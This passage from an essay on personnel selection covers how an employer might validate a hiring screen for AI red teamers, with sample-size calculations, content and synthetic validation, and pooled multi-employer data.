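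Schmidt and Hunter, in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods*, report that one standard deviation of output in managerial and professional jobs is about 48% of the average worker's output. A gain of 0.58 standard deviations would then mean about 28% more output per person. The 48% figure comes from jobs in which researchers could measure output, and output is much harder to measure in red teaming.

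Few employers hire at random, so 28% exaggerates the benefit. An employer using an unstructured interview with a validity of 0.19 would gain 0.33 standard deviations, or 16% more output. Replacing the interview with a screen whose validity is 0.33 adds another 12 percentage points. This is still a large gain for a few weeks of work, but it is an average. About 27% of the people hired, or one or two of the five, would perform worse than the average applicant.

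### Why one employer can rarely validate its own screen

To check the screen, the employer would correlate the scores of the people it hired with their later performance. The usual standard is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists. The number of people required is approximately

*n* = (2.80 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 2.80 combines the 80% power with the usual 5% limit on false positives.

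| Correlation among those hired | Hires needed | Years at five hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 70 | 14 |
| 0.26 | 114 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 194 | 39 |
| 0.14 | about 400 | 80 |

The figure of 70 hires is a best case. With ordinary performance ratings, an employer would see a correlation closer to the uncorrected 0.26 for work samples. Range restriction can lower the correlation more. If the employer hires the top tenth of applicants based on the test alone, a true correlation of 0.33 falls to about 0.14 among the people it hires.

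After five years and 25 hires, an observed correlation of 0.33 would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.64. By then, the employer would probably have replaced most of the tasks.

### Evidence that an employer can get sooner

The employer can argue that the screen is valid because it consists of the job's important tasks. To check this, the employer shows each task to ten experienced red teamers and asks whether the skill it tests is essential to the job. A common index subtracts half the panel size from the number who say yes, then divides the result by half the panel size, so eight out of ten gives 0.6. This check takes an afternoon and would catch a screen made only of jailbreaks.

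But resemblance to the job doesn't guarantee that a test predicts anything. The psychologist Kevin Murphy titled one article "Content validation is useful for many things, but validity isn't one of them". Smith describes three tests for sewing machine operators that were almost identical to parts of the job. Their correlations with the operators' piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08. Earnings may have been a bad measure of skill, but the experts who approved the tests could not have known whether the tests or the earnings measure was at fault.

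**Synthetic validation** estimates how well a test will work in a new job from evidence about the job's components. Johnson, Steel and colleagues describe two main techniques in *Validation Is Like Motor Oil* (2010). Job component validity uses a test's record across many jobs to predict how well it will work in a job with a given profile. With a job requirements matrix, researchers estimate how well the test predicts performance on each component, using data from people in any job that includes that component, and then combine the estimates.

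Suppose that a screen correlates at 0.30 with eliciting failures, 0.25 with harm recognition, 0.20 with judging severity, and 0.15 each with choosing what to test and reporting. If the five parts matter equally and every pair of them correlates at *c*, the validity for the whole job is

*r* = (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.15) / √(5 + 20*c*)

At *c* = 0.3 this gives 0.32. It gives 0.47 if the parts are unrelated and 0.25 if they correlate at 0.6, because they then partly measure the same thing. Since *c* is unknown for red teamers, the estimate is very uncertain even if the other five numbers are right.

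The method has helped other small teams. *Synthetic Validity* (Nei, 2015) summarises a conference session where researchers described using it to choose mental ability tests for arson investigators on a bomb squad and for US Air Force intelligence analysts. Another presentation applied it to 40 jobs that already had ordinary validation studies and found support for its accuracy. The summary comes from Hogan, a company that sells hiring tests. A new red-teaming challenge would also have no data behind it, unlike mental ability tests, which have been studied for decades, so its component correlations would be mostly guesses.

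Harvey (2010), in *Motor Oil or Snake Oil*, is less enthusiastic and calls the method a tool, not a panacea. Murphy (2010), in *Synthetic Validity*, defends the idea but notes how little employers use it, comparing it to monogamy, "universally admired but not widely practiced". According to Nei, an earlier edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) permits alternatives to a local study.

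**Pooling data** from several employers would give the most direct answer. Fourteen employers that each hire five people a year would together make 70 hires in a year. Because managers at different employers will differ in how generously they rate people, researchers would have to compare each person only with colleagues at the same employer, which raises the number of employers needed to about 18. They would all need to use the same core tasks and the same measure of performance, such as the number of distinct flaws each person finds, weighted by severity.

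Johnson and colleagues proposed a shared database of this kind for the whole American economy, and McCloy, Putka and Gibby took up the idea in *Developing an Online Synthetic Validation Tool* (2010). Red teaming is a much smaller field, so agreement is easier to reach but privacy is harder to protect, because people might recognise a colleague in the data. Competitors may also hesitate to share their tasks. A university or government institute could hold the tasks and scores and publish only the results.

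Current staff can take the screen before any applicant does. With 20 testers, the employer would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it were about 0.6 or higher, so failing to find one would be weak evidence against the screen. The trial is more useful for finding faults in the screen. The answer key may be wrong if the team's best judge of medical harm does badly on the medical outputs, and the tasks are too easy if everyone gets nearly full marks.

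Scores from the first 50 applicants are enough to check whether the two raters agree and whether scores from the first sitting predict scores from the second. The employer should keep every score, including those of rejected applicants, and hide the scores from the managers who rate the new hires. It could also add one experimental task that doesn't count towards the hiring decision, which would reduce range restriction for that task. These steps would give the employer usable data to contribute to a pooled study, though they wouldn't validate the screen in its first year.
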